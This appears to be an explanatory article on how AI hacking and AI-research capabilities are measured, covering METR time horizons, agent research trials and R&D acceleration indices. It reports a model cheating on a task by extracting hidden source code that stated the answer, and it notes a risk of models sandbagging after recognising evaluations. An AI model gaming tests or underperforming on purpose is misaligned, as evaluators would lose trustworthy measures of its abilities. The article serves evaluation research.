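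Most of the expense of a hacking test is in building it. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs used about $2,000 of computing, so testing another model is cheap compared with a biology trial that has to recruit new participants each time. AISI also has to contain the models, so it ran Zero Energy offline and monitored what they did. Containment becomes more important as models get better at breaking out of networks.

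AISI's five months of work were useful even though models beat the range quickly, because the first models to succeed provided strong evidence on whether current models had reached the threshold. A range that no model could solve for two years would be convenient for tracking progress, but it would leave that question open. Capture-the-flag scores near 100% would have left people arguing about whether the puzzles were hard enough.

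Zero Energy can also still separate models less capable than Astra. AISI expects to test models from other developers, and a failure by one of those models would now be informative because a route is known to exist. Testers would still have to watch for sandbagging, because OpenAI's system card, which Zvi quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

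For stronger models, AISI can make the existing range harder instead of building a new one. According to Mathur, it plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models separately from outside and inside it. The separate tests would show whether a model that can take over the network from inside can also break in. Restoring the missing Windows protections and adding a security team would make the range more like a hardened target, although human defenders would make each run far more expensive and harder to repeat exactly.

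Testers can also build less by using real products, as Irregular does. Software companies keep fixing flaws and releasing new versions, so testers keep getting new hardened targets and don't have to guess how a real defence would work. But they have to report every new flaw to the maker, as OpenAI is doing with the two that Astra found during the V8 test. Each fix changes the target, so a model tested later doesn't face quite the same test.

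## How is the ability to do AI research tested?

Most tests of AI research ability cover only programming, while developers' thresholds also cover the rest of the research process. Researchers have to choose a question, decide which experiment would answer it and judge whether the result means anything, and they may have to give up an idea after weeks of work. Research rarely has as clear an endpoint as a hacking test, where the model either obtains the administrator's credential or doesn't.

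Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the smaller claim that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

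Other claims are about the pace of progress, and Anthropic's system cards use a doubling of that pace as their yardstick. A company could double its pace without any model that can do research alone, if AI assistants made all its researchers much faster. It could also automate many small tasks and hardly speed up, because another part of the work was holding it back.

Short exercises test much less than either kind of claim covers. In one benchmark, described in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. But the model didn't have to choose the question or the method, and it knew what result to look for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many harder tests that have the same limitation,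 such as improving a small language model within a fixed time. A program scores the result on a measure that somebody else picked, so the model never has to decide what would count as progress.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether models can do longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times.

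The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length, which gives the chance of success as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve falls to 80%.

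On METR's original set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly *h* ÷ *t*, the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. The model would then succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. For someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five, the relevant horizon is 15 minutes.

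METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and models usually finish much faster. The people timed are new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. A researcher who had worked on a project for a year could probably finish a "two-hour" task on it much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of that researcher's work. A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

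A model's 50% horizon also depends on the set of tasks. GPT-5's was 137 minutes on the original set and 214 minutes on a larger set, which METR (2026) used to re-estimate 14 models in January. METR says most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide.

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what the enlarged task set could measure. The Decoder reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

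Suppose, for example, that the longest tasks take 16 hours and *β* is 1. A model that succeeds on 60% of them has a horizon of about 24 hours, and one that succeeds on 70% has a horizon of about 37 hours. If there were only ten such tasks, one extra success would be enough to raise the horizon from about 24 hours to about 37.

In November, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information's account, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach tasks of a working month in seven or eight months. This forecast would apply only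 to tasks like METR's, which may not include research projects.

### How cheating changes the result

METR's June 2026 attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on how the model's attempts are marked. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

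| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | In eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 1.4 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 9 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 33 |

Depending on the row, the same attempts show either that the model is slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 or that it can do more than six weeks' work. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust.

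METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is the most sensible of the three methods for a claim about research ability, because a copied answer is no evidence that the model could have found the answer itself. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might also help.

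METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't come from the test METR had set out to run.

### Would a colleague accept the work?

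Even when a model doesn't cheat, whether its work counts as a success depends on who grades it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its code change passes automatic tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without telling them who had written each one.

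The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their inconsistency. To measure it, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the automatic tests were 24 percentage points higher than those from the maintainers.

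Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

The human solutions in this sample changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used 18 much harder problems, whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and again found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

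Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had the maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. The sample is small, but it suggests that excessive strictness doesn't cancel out the 24 points.

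Benchmark scores leave out the time people spend reading and repairing the code a model writes, and this seems to affect real work. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench problems unaided.

### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble its earlier data. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original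 authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

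The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors', but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked AI reviewers for comments, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same faults.

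Before the results came in, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. They were wrong, even though they were specialists. People who design tests for a capability threshold have to make the same kind of guess about which part of the job will be hard for a model.

The original authors had spent months on their questions. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a *β* of 1 (both guesses for illustration), a model would have only a 7% chance of completing a 500-hour project, so a rejection would be unsurprising even if research needed no special judgment. How the agents failed is better evidence about judgment than the rejections. They stopped early, with money left, on papers that their own reviewers kept rejecting, rather than running out of time or breaking down under accumulated errors.

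Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review by a conference would avoid that bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

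Kirgis and colleagues raise a more important doubt: nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of the work may consist of raising a known score, which models can be very good at. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on a research problem with a numerical score, in which AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. If most progress comes from work like that, the failures in the shadow evaluations matter less for the claim about pace, but they would still count heavily against a claim of full automation, which includes choosing the problem.

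METR's November tests suggest that models' judgment is still weak. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A comparison group of human proposals would make the first result easier to interpret, because many evaluations that people propose are useless too.

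### Records of real work

Developers can study how their own staff use AI instead of designing a test. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which of the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents succeeded, excluding those with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

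An eight-hour time horizon differs from a successful eight-hour task at OpenAI because the models METR tests work alone on tasks with complete instructions, while OpenAI's researchers can correct an agent when it goes wrong. The intervention figure is consistent with the research intern claim, which specifies human direction, and is evidence against any stronger claim. It doesn't show how much help the agents needed, since a one-word reply and a complete change of plan both count as interventions.

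OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. A decision about what to study may take only a few sentences, so this share probably understates how much planning matters. But OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records should replace METR's chart. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, but researchers tend to hand over harder jobs as models improve, which could hold down the success rate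 even while ability grows. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person only partly corrects for this.

Anthropic's index covers a larger share of the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its AI research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

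We can't tell much about the pace of the work from these figures alone. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the steps have to follow one another, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the gain from speeding up part of a program. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. But if AI made 90% of the work 2.25 times faster, the pace would double. The index doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because AL3 doesn't specify how much time the AI saves.

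### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's system cards had not shown a sustained doubling. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes about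 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain.

A threshold of 2 lies inside that interval, so the measurement can neither confirm nor rule out a doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

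METR measured the pace of AI progress with an index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. If companies have become better mainly at training models for such tasks, the index will rise faster without a matching rise in the ability to do research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

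Surveys of staff give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The two figures needn't conflict, because by the formula above, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already recommended larger samples, different framing and finer response options for Anthropic's surveys.

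Records of real work are closer than any test to showing whether a model can do AI research, because they include the unclear instructions, waiting and human corrections that test designers remove. But the developer chooses the records, decides what "leads" means and reports the result. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the records. A company could have reasons to err either way, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one avoids triggering its own safeguards. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants others to be able to reproduce the index and third parties to validate it. Outsiders could start by re-rating a random sample of the same records.

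METR's visit to Anthropic shows the value and the limits of outside checking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

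Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern about methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the rule Anthropic uses to decide whether it has crossed its threshold, because it could publish that rule without revealing how it trains its models.
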